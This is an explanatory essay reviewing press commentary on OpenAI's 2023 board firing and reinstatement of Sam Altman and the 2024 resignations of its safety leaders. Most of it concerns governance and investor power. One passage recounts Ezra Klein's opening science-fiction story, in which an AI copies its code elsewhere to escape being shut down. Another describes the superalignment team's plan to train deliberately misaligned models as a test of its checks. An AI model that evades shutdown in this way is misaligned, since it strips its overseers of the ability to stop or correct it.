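# Opinion columns on OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and the 2024 departures of its safety leaders

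## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023 and May 2024

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board of directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days it had agreed to take him back. In May 2024 the two researchers who led the company's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people resigned within hours of each other. Newspaper and magazine columnists read both episodes as a contest between safety and commerce. They disagreed about whether the episodes had discredited people who worry about catastrophic AI risk (the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) or had made their warnings more believable.

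The commentary includes columns by regular writers, editorials giving the view of the newspaper or magazine itself, and guest essays by outsiders. News analysis, in which a reporter interprets events, falls between these and plain reporting. Most of the commentary was written for readers who had followed the news that week.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

A group of Silicon Valley investors and entrepreneurs, including Altman and Elon Musk, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's *Charter* defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *OpenAI's alignment problem* (Platformer newsletter, 20 November 2023), the technology journalist Casey Newton recounts that the founders had also considered a government project and an ordinary startup. They saw no feasible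 way to start a government project, and they did not want a single profit-making company to own something so powerful.

The nonprofit soon ran short of money. The founders had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI says only about $130 million arrived, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the largest investor, with more than $13 billion committed by the time of the crisis, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023). Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. The nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had reached AGI, so it could in effect decide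 where Microsoft's rights ended.

Investors had no seats on that board. Three scholars of nonprofit law, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), describe the formal control structure in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. The nonprofit owned a company that managed both the main profit-making partnership, as its general partner, and the subsidiary in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Investors in the partnership agreed to these terms, and the subsidiary's operating agreement included a warning that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The directors owed their legal duty to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose. In its charter, OpenAI described the duty more broadly: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Outsiders could not vote the directors out, because the bylaws gave a majority of the board the power to add and remove members.

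In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors needed one more vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever voted with them.

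OpenAI changed this structure in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission alongside profit. At that point the nonprofit held 26% of the corporation and Microsoft roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the nonprofit kept the right to appoint and replace the corporation's directors.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

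On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving. After a review, the board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it no longer had confidence in him. The directors gave no examples. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, but expected him to stay on as president. He quit the same day. The New York Times reported that Microsoft had one minute's notice of the announcement and that other investors found out from social media.

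On Saturday Altman posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and prominent employees, including Murati, replied with heart emojis. On Sunday he went back to the office at Murati's invitation, wearing a guest badge, while talks about his return continued. The talks failed. That night the four directors told staff in a memo that they stood by their decision, and they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Newton thought the board's silence over the weekend had made Altman the hero of the story.

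On Monday 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. A few hours later Sutskever changed sides. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote, as quoted in Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, a newsletter account of the week. He also signed an open letter in which employees told the directors they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, and said Microsoft had promised positions for everyone, according to the text in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) cited people with direct knowledge who said 747 of 770 employees had signed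 by the end of the day.

The signatories also claimed in the letter that the board had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with the company's mission. Many commentators picked up this allegation. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter and reported the claim in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023). The claim deserves some caution because it came from the directors' opponents in the middle of a fight. It is also less strange than it sounds, because the mission is that AGI should benefit everyone, and under the charter OpenAI counts that mission as fulfilled if its work helps somebody else to achieve it.

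The board held out into Tuesday, while venture capital investors looked into suing. Late that evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board, and newspapers around the world reported it on Wednesday 22 November. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, listed the new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to keep a seat. The Harvard Law Review's later summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, attributed Altman's reinstatement to Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force".

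Neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board at that point, and the new directors had agreed to an investigation of the firing. At the end of November, Altman and Taylor confirmed the terms in messages to staff, published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, and added that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer at board meetings. In December the board chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the investigation.

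### What the public had heard about the motive

By the end of that week people at OpenAI had given several explanations for the firing, and they did not fit together well.

The board's own statements were limited to Altman's honesty and its ability to supervise the company. In the Sunday memo, the directors wrote that his "lack of transparency" had undermined that ability, again without citing an incident. Sutskever's explanation to employees sounded broader. He said the firing was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", meaning its duty to see that AGI benefits all of humanity. (Read places the remark just after the firing, but Newton places it at a staff meeting on the Saturday.) Newton wrote that some employees took the remark as a hint that the board thought OpenAI was moving too fast.

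Two executives then denied that safety had been the issue. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or the company's handling of money, business, safety, security or privacy. He called it a breakdown in communication. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) contains the full memo. Early on Monday Shear (2023) posted that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

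Neither Lightcap nor Shear had taken part in the decision. Lightcap wrote that it had taken everyone by surprise, and he was relaying what he had gathered from conversations with the board. Shear had been in the job for less than a day, and his denial was narrowly worded. Directors can lose faith that a chief executive tells them enough to judge whether the company is being careful, without disagreeing with him about a particular product, so Shear's denial and Sutskever's remark about the mission could both be true. But no director who voted for the firing had publicly named a safety dispute as the reason, and two executives had denied that there was one. Columnists who wrote that week that the board fired Altman over safety were making an inference, and the testimony needed to check it came later.

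Columnists could draw on press reports about why the board fired Altman, but these suggested different explanations. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) collects the main ones. Altman had reportedly complained to Toner about a research paper that he thought too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and had then tried to get her off the board. Reuters suggested that a research advance called Q* had caused alarm, a theory that other sources soon played down. Newton pointed to Altman's outside ventures, including a planned chip company that might speed up the whole field. The dispute over the paper looks like a power struggle, the Q* story like a safety scare and the chip company like a conflict of interest.

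### Effective altruists and "doomers"

Much of the commentary focused on the directors' beliefs. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Parts of the movement prioritize catastrophic AI risk, and Newton notes that its groups were early funders of research on the subject. The movement's reputation had collapsed a year earlier along with that of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent adherent who defrauded customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. By November 2023, calling someone an effective altruist was close to an accusation. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, complained of "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", where "EA" means effective altruism and "decel" means someone who wants to slow AI down. Of the four directors who voted for the firing, however, Newton and Read link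 only two to the movement.

"Doomer" is a usually dismissive label for someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Its counterpart is "boomer", which The Economist used in 2023 for people who play down such fears and want AI developed fast. Read considers the division glib. Many researchers think AGI is impossible or very far off, and others worry about some dangers but not the rest. Both labels could apply to OpenAI, or neither, because it was rushing to build a technology that it officially regarded as possibly fatal. Four months before the crisis, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

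### The exits of May 2024

That warning came with the launch of a new group, the superalignment team. Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers or users intend. The usual methods in 2023 depended on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI argued that people could not reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning stronger systems. To test the method, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its checks detected the misalignment. The team set itself a four-year deadline. Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team.

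OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing power, mainly from specialised chips. The promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, not any that OpenAI acquired later, and it left unclear how the share would be spread over the four years. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

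Sutskever did not return to work after the November crisis, according to Kahn's sources. On 14 May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that he was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would succeed him as chief scientist. In a warm farewell, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Leike followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned". Leike did not give his reasons until Friday 17 May, in a thread that accused the company of neglecting safety. Other safety researchers had already gone, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who left, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking.

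The team disbanded that same Friday. OpenAI said it was moving the work into its other research groups and had begun doing so "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). About 25 people moved to other jobs in the company. Altman replied that Leike was right and there was a lot more to do. On Saturday, he and Brockman published a longer defence of the company's approach.

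Kahn's report on the computing pledge appeared on 21 May. Six people familiar with the team's work told him it never received anything close to the promised share, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after November, although one source said it had existed from the start. All spoke anonymously. Some feared for their jobs and some for their shares, because OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to disparage the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

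### Danger, judgment and power

Columnists used these events to answer three easily confused questions: whether catastrophic AI risk is real, whether the people who warned of it showed good judgment, and whether those people had any power.

Whether the risk is real depends on the technology. If a system much smarter than people would be hard to control, a badly handled firing does not make it any easier. A resignation can be slightly better evidence, because the person leaving may have seen things that outsiders haven't, but it is still indirect.

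Newton wrote that the directors got almost everything wrong but "were right to worry about the terms on which we build the future". Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz judged them less harshly, arguing that if the directors acted because they could no longer supervise Altman, they were doing what charity law required of them.

After both episodes, commentators judged that the supporters of faster AI development had the upper hand. Mathew Ingram concluded in Columbia Journalism Review in November 2023 that those in favour of accelerating AI research "appear to have won the day", and in May 2024 Axios described the people who wanted to slow it down as "in retreat across the AI industry". Both judgments could be correct whether or not the danger is real. To conclude that the losing side was wrong because it lost, a columnist has to assume that the people who defeated the board had weighed the danger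 and found it small. But as the three law scholars pointed out, OpenAI's employees and investors had another reason to want Altman back, because they held a stake in a company worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

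## November 2023: columns that said money had beaten safety

OpenAI announced Altman's return late on a Tuesday, and within a day several columnists had concluded that the directors had put safety first and lost to people with money at stake. This was the most common reading of the week, but the writers who shared it disagreed about how bad the result was, whether anybody could have prevented it, and whether to take the directors' fears seriously.

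### Two visions of AI and one winner

In *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, described OpenAI's board crisis as a fight between two visions of AI. In one, AI is a tool like the steam engine or the personal computer, which could bring a new era of prosperity and make businesses a lot of money. In the other, it is closer to an alien life form, which people must restrain in case it takes over and kills everyone. Roose thought Altman's return had ended the fight: "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost."

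Roose explained the outcome partly by how AI had changed since OpenAI began in 2015. Powerful AI was then still a thought experiment, and many people in the field wanted to protect it from market forces. By 2023 millions of people were using ChatGPT every day, and companies were spending billions on AI in the hope of cutting labour costs. He presented Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as typical of the earlier period, and the new directors as the business leaders one would expect to oversee a large commercial project. He suggested that the outcome was perhaps inevitable, because people who wanted to slow down such an important technology were unlikely to govern it for long, "not when so much money was at stake".

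The two visions were less separate than the names of Roose's teams imply, and Altman belonged in part to both teams. Kenan Malik (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, his Observer column of 26 November, recalled that Altman had told the New Yorker about his stockpile of guns, gold and antibiotics for a possible collapse. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* noted that Altman, like other AI executives, had said the technology could one day lead to a global apocalypse.

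Charlie Warzel's Atlantic article *The Money Always Wins* focused more on how Microsoft had used its position. In a passage that the blogger Jason Kottke quoted at the time, Warzel noted that much of Microsoft's investment reportedly came as computing power instead of cash, and that Microsoft used it as leverage to reopen negotiations. Its job offer to Altman and Brockman then protected it whatever the board did, because Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's data and intellectual property if the two men returned and could absorb the company if they did not. Altman would also come out ahead either way, and Warzel called the result a triumph of a "Bay Area operator and dealmaker" over OpenAI's charter.

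Brian Merchant's column in the Los Angeles Times ran under the headline "OpenAI's board had safety concerns. Big Tech obliterated them in 48 hours." The Guardian argued in an editorial that the changes to the board did more for shareholders than for humanity. Ezra Klein wrote in The New York Times that the board's power to fire Altman had turned out to be worth little.

### How bad it was, and whether anyone could have stopped it

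Roose was fairly detached about the result and pointed out that it was good news for the thousands of businesses that depended on OpenAI's models. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, two professors at MIT, were alarmed. In a guest essay for the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI's drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence* (2023), they predicted that a small elite would now impose its vision of technology on everyone else, and that "most of us will not enjoy the consequences".

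Acemoglu and Johnson were worried about harm to jobs, wages and democracy rather than extinction. They thought digital technology had already done such harm, and gave social media as their example. They blamed venture capitalists, who put most of their money into whatever grows fastest, even if the product loses huge sums and does great harm to society. They argued that a traditional market would not support companies run this way. OpenAI could grow like this without the usual venture capitalists because it had Microsoft's backing. Their complaint is narrower than Roose's headline about capitalists. They objected to pursuing growth regardless of losses or social harm, and left open the possibility that a differently financed AI industry would behave better.

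Ed Zitron's opinion article for Scientific American, *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, reached a similar conclusion in angrier language. He wrote that a group of extremely rich people had conspired to defang a nonprofit because they disliked one of its personnel decisions. He expected the new OpenAI to chase revenue, users and capabilities without caring whether its products improved, even as it sold them for use in fields such as the life sciences. Zitron also noted that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion that Microsoft invested in 2023, because the money came in instalments and mostly as cloud computing credits. This gave Microsoft more leverage than it would have had if it had already paid in full.

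Katharina Pistor, a professor of comparative law at Columbia, thought none of this was new. In *In AI, Capital Wins Again*, a Project Syndicate commentary that The Jordan Times also carried, she argued that historically, when people have competing visions for an innovative product or business model, capital usually wins. One of her examples was the asset manager BlackRock. Its head, Larry Fink, predicted a "tectonic shift" towards sustainable investment in 2022, but the firm soon downgraded climate change from an investment strategy to a mere risk factor. Her other example was banking. States let private banks create most of the money in circulation and rescue them in a crisis, and few have tried to take back control because they fear that capital would leave.

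Neither of these examples is a contest over the future of a new product, so they support a slightly different claim from hers. Both show that promises to put the public first are hard to enforce against people who control a lot of money, which resembles what happened at OpenAI. But two chosen cases cannot show what "usually" happens, and there are cases on the other side. Maria Aspan's Fortune news analysis, *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (2023), cited Felix Salmon of Axios on Patagonia and Novo Nordisk, where a nonprofit uses a company's earnings to fund its own work. Salmon thought OpenAI was different because its nonprofit and its business had incompatible goals. If he is right, the lesson applies to a nonprofit that tries to restrain the company it depends on, not to nonprofit ownership in general.

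Will Dunn (2023), in *OpenAI has executed its turbulent priests* in the New Statesman, argued that "the money was always going to win" because OpenAI's structure gave the directors a power they could never really use. He compared them to Thomas More, the chancellor whom Henry VIII beheaded for refusing to accept the king's divorce, and wrote that, like More, they had forgotten that priests exist to anoint power, "not to tell power what to do". OpenAI had invited investors to think of their money as a donation, but Satya Nadella had not committed $13 billion in that spirit. The company had lost an estimated half a billion dollars or more in the previous year and needed somebody who could absorb such losses.

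The comparison with priests led Dunn into a mistake. He wrote that the board existed to decide when the machine was sentient and to make sure the new consciousness was moral. But OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, not consciousness, and deciding whether a system meets that definition is a much more ordinary job than Dunn made it sound. Religious imagery was popular that week, and writers applied it to both sides. Acemoglu and Johnson called Altman one of the "high priests" of uncontrolled growth, while The Nation treated the dispute as a schism within one faith.

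Dunn and Pistor agreed that OpenAI's board was bound to lose, but they differed on what governments can do. Dunn concluded that AI companies will never regulate themselves and that only government regulation can control investments of this size. Pistor wrote that if states cannot protect their own citizens from capital, nobody should be surprised that a small nonprofit failed. If she is right about states, the regulation Dunn wants may fail too. He partly conceded the problem, complaining that lobbyists, including OpenAI's, were already weakening the European Union's AI Act.

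### Brooks and Dowd on people and culture

Two New York Times columnists wrote less about capital than about the sort of people running OpenAI. One of them, David Brooks, thought the company had benefited from a "fruitful contradiction" between its idealistic research culture and its commercial ambition. In *The Fight for the Soul of A.I.*, he asked whether Altman, after his return, would preserve that contradiction or give in to the pressure to move fast. He left the question open, which makes his column a useful check on those that said money had beaten safety.

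Maureen Dowd focused on character in *OpenAI, Elon Musk (who's the good guy), and the coming apocalypse*, a column that the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette carried on 5 December. When she interviewed the founders in 2016, they presented themselves as humanity's guard against runaway AI, and Sutskever told her they were not trying to enrich themselves. She now compared OpenAI to an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which friendly aliens bring a book called *To Serve Man*, which people discover too late is a cookbook. She wrote that Altman had become less interested in peril than in investors.

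Dowd's column treats money mainly as one temptation among several. She described "egos crashing, temperaments colliding, ambition and greed soaring", and suggested that Altman may have provoked the revolt by reducing Sutskever's role at the company. Her hero was Elon Musk, whom she praised for his passion about the danger of rogue AI. She gave little weight to his own stake in the argument, although he had launched a competing company, xAI, that July. The column works better as a record of how the founders had once talked about themselves than as an explanation of the firing, because personal friction of this kind exists in most companies and rarely leads a board to dismiss its chief executive without warning.

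### The argument in steps

Apart from Brooks and Dowd, these writers relied on roughly the same argument, although none of them set it out formally:

1. The directors fired Altman to protect safety.
2. Investors and employees fought to bring him back in order to protect their money.
3. The investors and employees won.
4. Therefore commerce, and not concern for safety, now governs AI.

Each step was open to question on the evidence available in November 2023.

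### Whether the board acted for safety

The directors had accused Altman only of a lack of candour, and Lightcap and Shear had both denied that safety was the reason. The safety explanation still spread among both reporters and columnists. Semafor's *What we've learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023), a news report of 22 November, said the board had fired Altman for reasons "thought to be related" to its worries about AI risk. Columnists who adopted this explanation were following the news coverage as much as leading it.

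Several of the columnists were careful in explaining the firing. Acemoglu and Johnson wrote that "we may never know what really happened", then gave what they considered the most likely interpretation, that directors had become troubled by Altman's commercial emphasis and the rush to build more powerful models. Pistor wrote that the board acted "apparently" because most of its members saw a conflict between his ambitions and the company's mission. Dowd said that the facts were still unknown and put her theory about an alarming technical advance as a question. Zitron hedged less. He admitted that nobody knew why the board had fired Altman, "other than that it was a conflict between the for-profit and nonprofit sides", but whether it was such a conflict is the point in dispute.

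Roose was less careful. The subheading of his column described the fight as "at least partly" about visions of AI, but in the text he called it "most importantly" a fight between those visions. Merchant's headline presented the board's safety concerns as a fact. Malik hedged only slightly, writing that dread of a rogue AI "seems to have driven" the attempt to remove Altman. Adam D'Angelo also doesn't fit neatly into either of Roose's two teams, because he voted for the firing and then kept his seat on the board that was supposed to represent the other side.

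A better-supported explanation at the time was that some directors did not trust Altman. In Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, written before Altman's return, Ben Thompson quoted a fellow newsletter writer, Eric Newcomer, whose sources said that some directors found Altman dishonest and felt they could not oversee a company whose chief executive they did not believe. Thompson opposed the doomers, and a story in which they wrecked a successful business suited his views. But he wrote that he was wary of a narrative that confirmed what he already thought, and he accepted that the board might have had cause. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who knew some of the former directors, told Dunn that the complaint about candour suggested they were worried about Altman's urge to expand and his secrecy about it, more than about a new superintelligence. In December, BNN Bloomberg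 (2023) cited several people who said Altman had misrepresented directors' views to one another while trying to get Toner to resign.

This evidence supports a weaker version of the first step: the directors probably fired Altman because they felt unable to supervise him, on safety or anything else. A reader of Roose or Merchant, though, could easily have concluded that the directors had judged a particular system dangerous and tried to stop it.

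### Whether investors and employees acted for money

OpenAI's employees had a real financial interest in the outcome. When the board fired Altman, they were close to selling some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor, The Information) reported that the sale was in doubt. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that it would go ahead after all, and that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, perhaps more, and expected to finish the following month.

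Alyson Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, connected the sale to the employees' revolt. Writing in Fortune on the Monday of the crisis, she noted that the buyers had not yet wired the money and judged that the deal would almost certainly fail unless Altman came back. She also wrote that her understanding was that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the employees' letter. She did not name the firm or say how she knew, so the claim is only suggestive, but if true, it means the letter was partly the work of investors.

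Shontell's article also shows that OpenAI's investors had different interests. Hiring Altman suited Microsoft reasonably well, even if it might lose some of its investment in OpenAI. The move was potentially disastrous for Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive. They could not fund a new Altman company if he was working at Microsoft, and their shares in a hollowed-out OpenAI might become worthless. On Monday the venture capitalists needed Altman back at OpenAI much more than Microsoft did. Columnists who wrote about "capital" or "the money" tended to overlook this difference.

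The employees' financial interest does not prove that money motivated them, particularly as there were 747 of them. They demanded the one outcome that would save their share sale, which fits the money explanation, but people who admired Altman, or who had lost patience with directors who refused to explain themselves, would have demanded the same thing. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that Altman was popular inside the company and that the board would have lost a fight with him even if it had communicated well. Even Sutskever signed, and said he wanted to reunite the company.

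The money explanation fits Altman least well, because he held no equity in OpenAI. Thompson found this more worrying than reassuring. He thought the move to Microsoft, which offered access to OpenAI's technology and almost unlimited funds, partly supported the view that Altman mainly wanted power over AI.

### Whether they won, and what they won

Altman got his job back and three of the four directors who had fired him were gone, but his side did not win everything. Mathew Ingram wrote in Columbia Journalism Review that the return was "not an all-out victory", since Altman was now off the board and facing an investigation. The agreement also left the nonprofit in legal control. Roose wrote that any cautious voices on the new board would lack the old board's power to shut the company down in an instant. That was a fair guess about how the new directors would behave, but they had the same formal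 powers over the chief executive as the old board.

Zitron and Pistor went further than the evidence allowed. Zitron wrote that venture capitalists and Microsoft now controlled OpenAI, and Pistor thought it safe to assume that Microsoft would be "calling the shots" because Altman owed it his job. But Microsoft received only an observer's seat without a vote. The week had shown that Microsoft and the employees together could block a decision they hated. That was a considerable veto, but it is different from being able to direct the company's daily work. Altman also had some power over Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's models into its own products and had just seen almost the entire workforce side with him.

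The last step of the argument, from one company to the whole of AI, needs the most evidence. Roose mentioned two possible exceptions, Anthropic, which had set itself up as a public benefit corporation to gain some protection from market pressure, and the open-source AI movement, but he dismissed both as the last remnants of an older era. That was a forecast, and the events at OpenAI could not confirm it. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring also complicates the verdict that money had beaten safety, because it left the nonprofit with the right to appoint directors.

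A better argument for the conclusion barely depends on the firing. Thompson observed that AI had become so expensive to develop that, at least for some years, it would mainly benefit the largest companies. He admired the directors' willingness to act on the nonprofit's charter, but they had no leverage because they lacked the capital to be independent. He published this while Altman was on his way to Microsoft. Aspan wrote on Tuesday 21 November, before the crisis was resolved, that the nonprofit side was unlikely to win because it did not have the money. Both had grounds for saying that commercial interests would prevail whether Altman ended the week at Microsoft or at OpenAI. They would have been wrong if most of the employees had stayed and Microsoft had kept supplying OpenAI with computing power under the old board.

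If this is right, Roose's "now" is misleading. Commercial investors had gained their hold over OpenAI gradually from 2019, each time the nonprofit accepted money and computing power it could not replace. The directors discovered in November 2023 how strong that hold had become.

### Defeated or mistaken

Few of these writers argued that people who fear AI were wrong. Roose came closest to dismissing them. He called their worries "theoretical" and associated them with the AI world of a decade earlier, but gave no reason to think AI had become safer since. He argued that the industry had stopped listening to them. Pistor was more respectful. She compared AGI with Frankenstein's creature, accepted that it might destroy its makers, and gave the directors credit for trying. Dowd was the most alarmed, and argued that a cheerful man was the wrong person to lead a dangerous industry.

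Others sympathised with the directors without sharing their fear of catastrophe. Acemoglu and Johnson were encouraged that somebody in Silicon Valley still worried about guardrails, but the damage they described was social and economic. Dunn agreed with the directors that AI needed outside control, but scorned one of the main reasons people in their camp gave for it. He complained that Britain had wasted its chance to lead on regulation by concentrating on "the science fiction of self-aware super-intelligence".

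Malik is the real exception, because he said plainly that the fear was exaggerated. He argued that ChatGPT was superb at predicting the next word but could not grasp what words meant and had a negligible understanding of the world. He quoted Grady Booch, a chief scientist at IBM, who predicted that AGI would not arrive even in the lifetime of "your children's children". This argument depends on what AI systems could do in 2023, and it has become much weaker as they have improved.

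Malik's criticism of alignment holds up better. He raised the serious problem that people disagree about values, so a promise to align AI with "human values" leaves open whose values will count. He also argued that biased algorithms are biased because they are aligned with human values, since they learn from a world full of discrimination. But a hiring program that picks up a prejudice from old records is copying human behaviour, often against its builders' wishes. Such a program is misaligned in the narrower sense that OpenAI's researchers used.

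Malik's politics were otherwise close to those of Zitron and of Acemoglu and Johnson. He thought the danger was that a few powerful people would use technology to strengthen their position, and he suspected that talk of future catastrophe helped them by drawing attention away from the present. He distrusted the people who won at OpenAI as much as anyone did, but he thought the losers had been afraid of the wrong thing. On Kottke's site, a reader who commented under the passage from Warzel's article was harsher. The reader called it satisfying to set cautious people against the money, but thought the story was really about the incompetence of the self-appointed guardians of humanity's future.

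## Why the board could fire Altman but not keep him out

In June 2023, Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." He was touring the world to warn governments about the technology his company was building, and he presented the board as a safeguard. Five months later the directors fired him, but he was back within a week. The philosopher Toby Ord told WIRED, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad" (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

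Several columnists wrote mainly about this problem of control. They disagreed about whether OpenAI's structure was badly designed, whether the directors had misused a reasonable structure, or whether no company can be trusted to stop itself.

### Klein's off button

Klein (2023) began *The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess*, his New York Times column of 22 November, with a science fiction story. The designers of a powerful AI become frightened and try to shut it down, but find that it has already copied its code elsewhere. Klein thought something similar had happened at OpenAI, with the company escaping rather than an AI.

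In Klein's account, the nonprofit board existed to restrain the business and "was supposed to be able to push the off button". The best explanation he had heard for the firing was that Altman had made it hard for the directors to control the business, partly through what he told them and when, and partly through how fast he signed contracts and launched products. If so, the directors were doing the board's job when they fired him.

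Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not stop the directors from firing Altman, but he could make the firing pointless by offering Altman and OpenAI's staff jobs at Microsoft. Ezra Klein wrote that the business had "proved it can just reconstitute itself elsewhere". Even if OpenAI had closed for good, Google, Meta, Anthropic and others would have gone on building similar models and selling them in similar ways. Klein concluded that making AI serve humanity was a job for governments, but he was not confident that they could do it either.

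Klein's argument does not depend on the board having fired Altman over safety, because a board that cannot remove a chief executive it distrusts probably cannot remove one it considers dangerous. By early December Klein was convinced that safety was not the reason for the firing, as he said in a podcast quoted in New Savanna's *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023).

The button metaphor blurs the important difference between shutting down a model and replacing a manager. The directors did only the second, and no machine resisted them. The crisis showed that OpenAI's staff could continue their work elsewhere, which is a serious limit on a board's power. How serious depends on why the staff were willing to leave and what they would have found at their new workplace.

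### Why the staff and the board wanted different things

In his Bloomberg Opinion column of 21 November, *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance*, Matt Levine treated the crisis as an extreme case of an ordinary problem at charities. A charity's directors usually have other jobs, so they can focus solely on its mission. The staff care about the mission too, but they also have rent to pay. A charity that feeds the homeless may have to choose between more meals and higher salaries, and part of the board's job is to manage that conflict.

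At OpenAI the conflict was partly about the work itself. Levine pointed out that a nonprofit that wants to be the first to build AGI, but only if it can do so safely, has a hiring problem. The people talented and driven enough to get there first will probably be keener on AI than the mission calls for. People who are very nervous about AGI probably won't build it first, so the sensible solution is to hire the enthusiasts and have a board watch them. But the enthusiasts will see the directors as outsiders who don't understand the research and keep telling them to slow down.

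This also explains the alleged remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, which the staff quoted in their letter as proof that the board was unfit. "The mission is conditional," Levine wrote. If OpenAI could not build AGI safely, somebody would have to be willing to destroy the work, and the people who had built it would have too much at stake to make that decision. If he had to bet on whether the staff or the directors had judged the facts correctly, Levine would bet on the staff. He also noted that destroying OpenAI would not prevent rogue AI while competitors were eager to hire its researchers.

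Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, was more willing to take the directors' side in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (Fortune commentary, 27 November 2023). She argued that their duty to the mission gave them cause to act if they thought the chief executive was not serving it. If the mission called for caution, caution was in her view a worthy goal even if most investors disliked it. She also thought Altman's work on starting two other companies was some evidence that he had not put OpenAI first.

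Skeet's defence has a weakness that she partly acknowledged. Even if the directors had good reasons for firing Altman, they may not have considered what would happen afterwards. Their duty to the mission required them to, because directors must also look after the organisation's assets, and OpenAI could not do research if most of its staff left or its funding ran out.

Skeet also criticized Helen Toner for publishing a paper about OpenAI while sitting on its board. She thought this could breach a director's duty of loyalty, and that Toner should have resigned if she felt strongly about writing the paper. This is debatable, because directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose. A paper that embarrassed the company might still have served the purpose of making AI safe, although a director who writes one can expect conflict with the chief executive.

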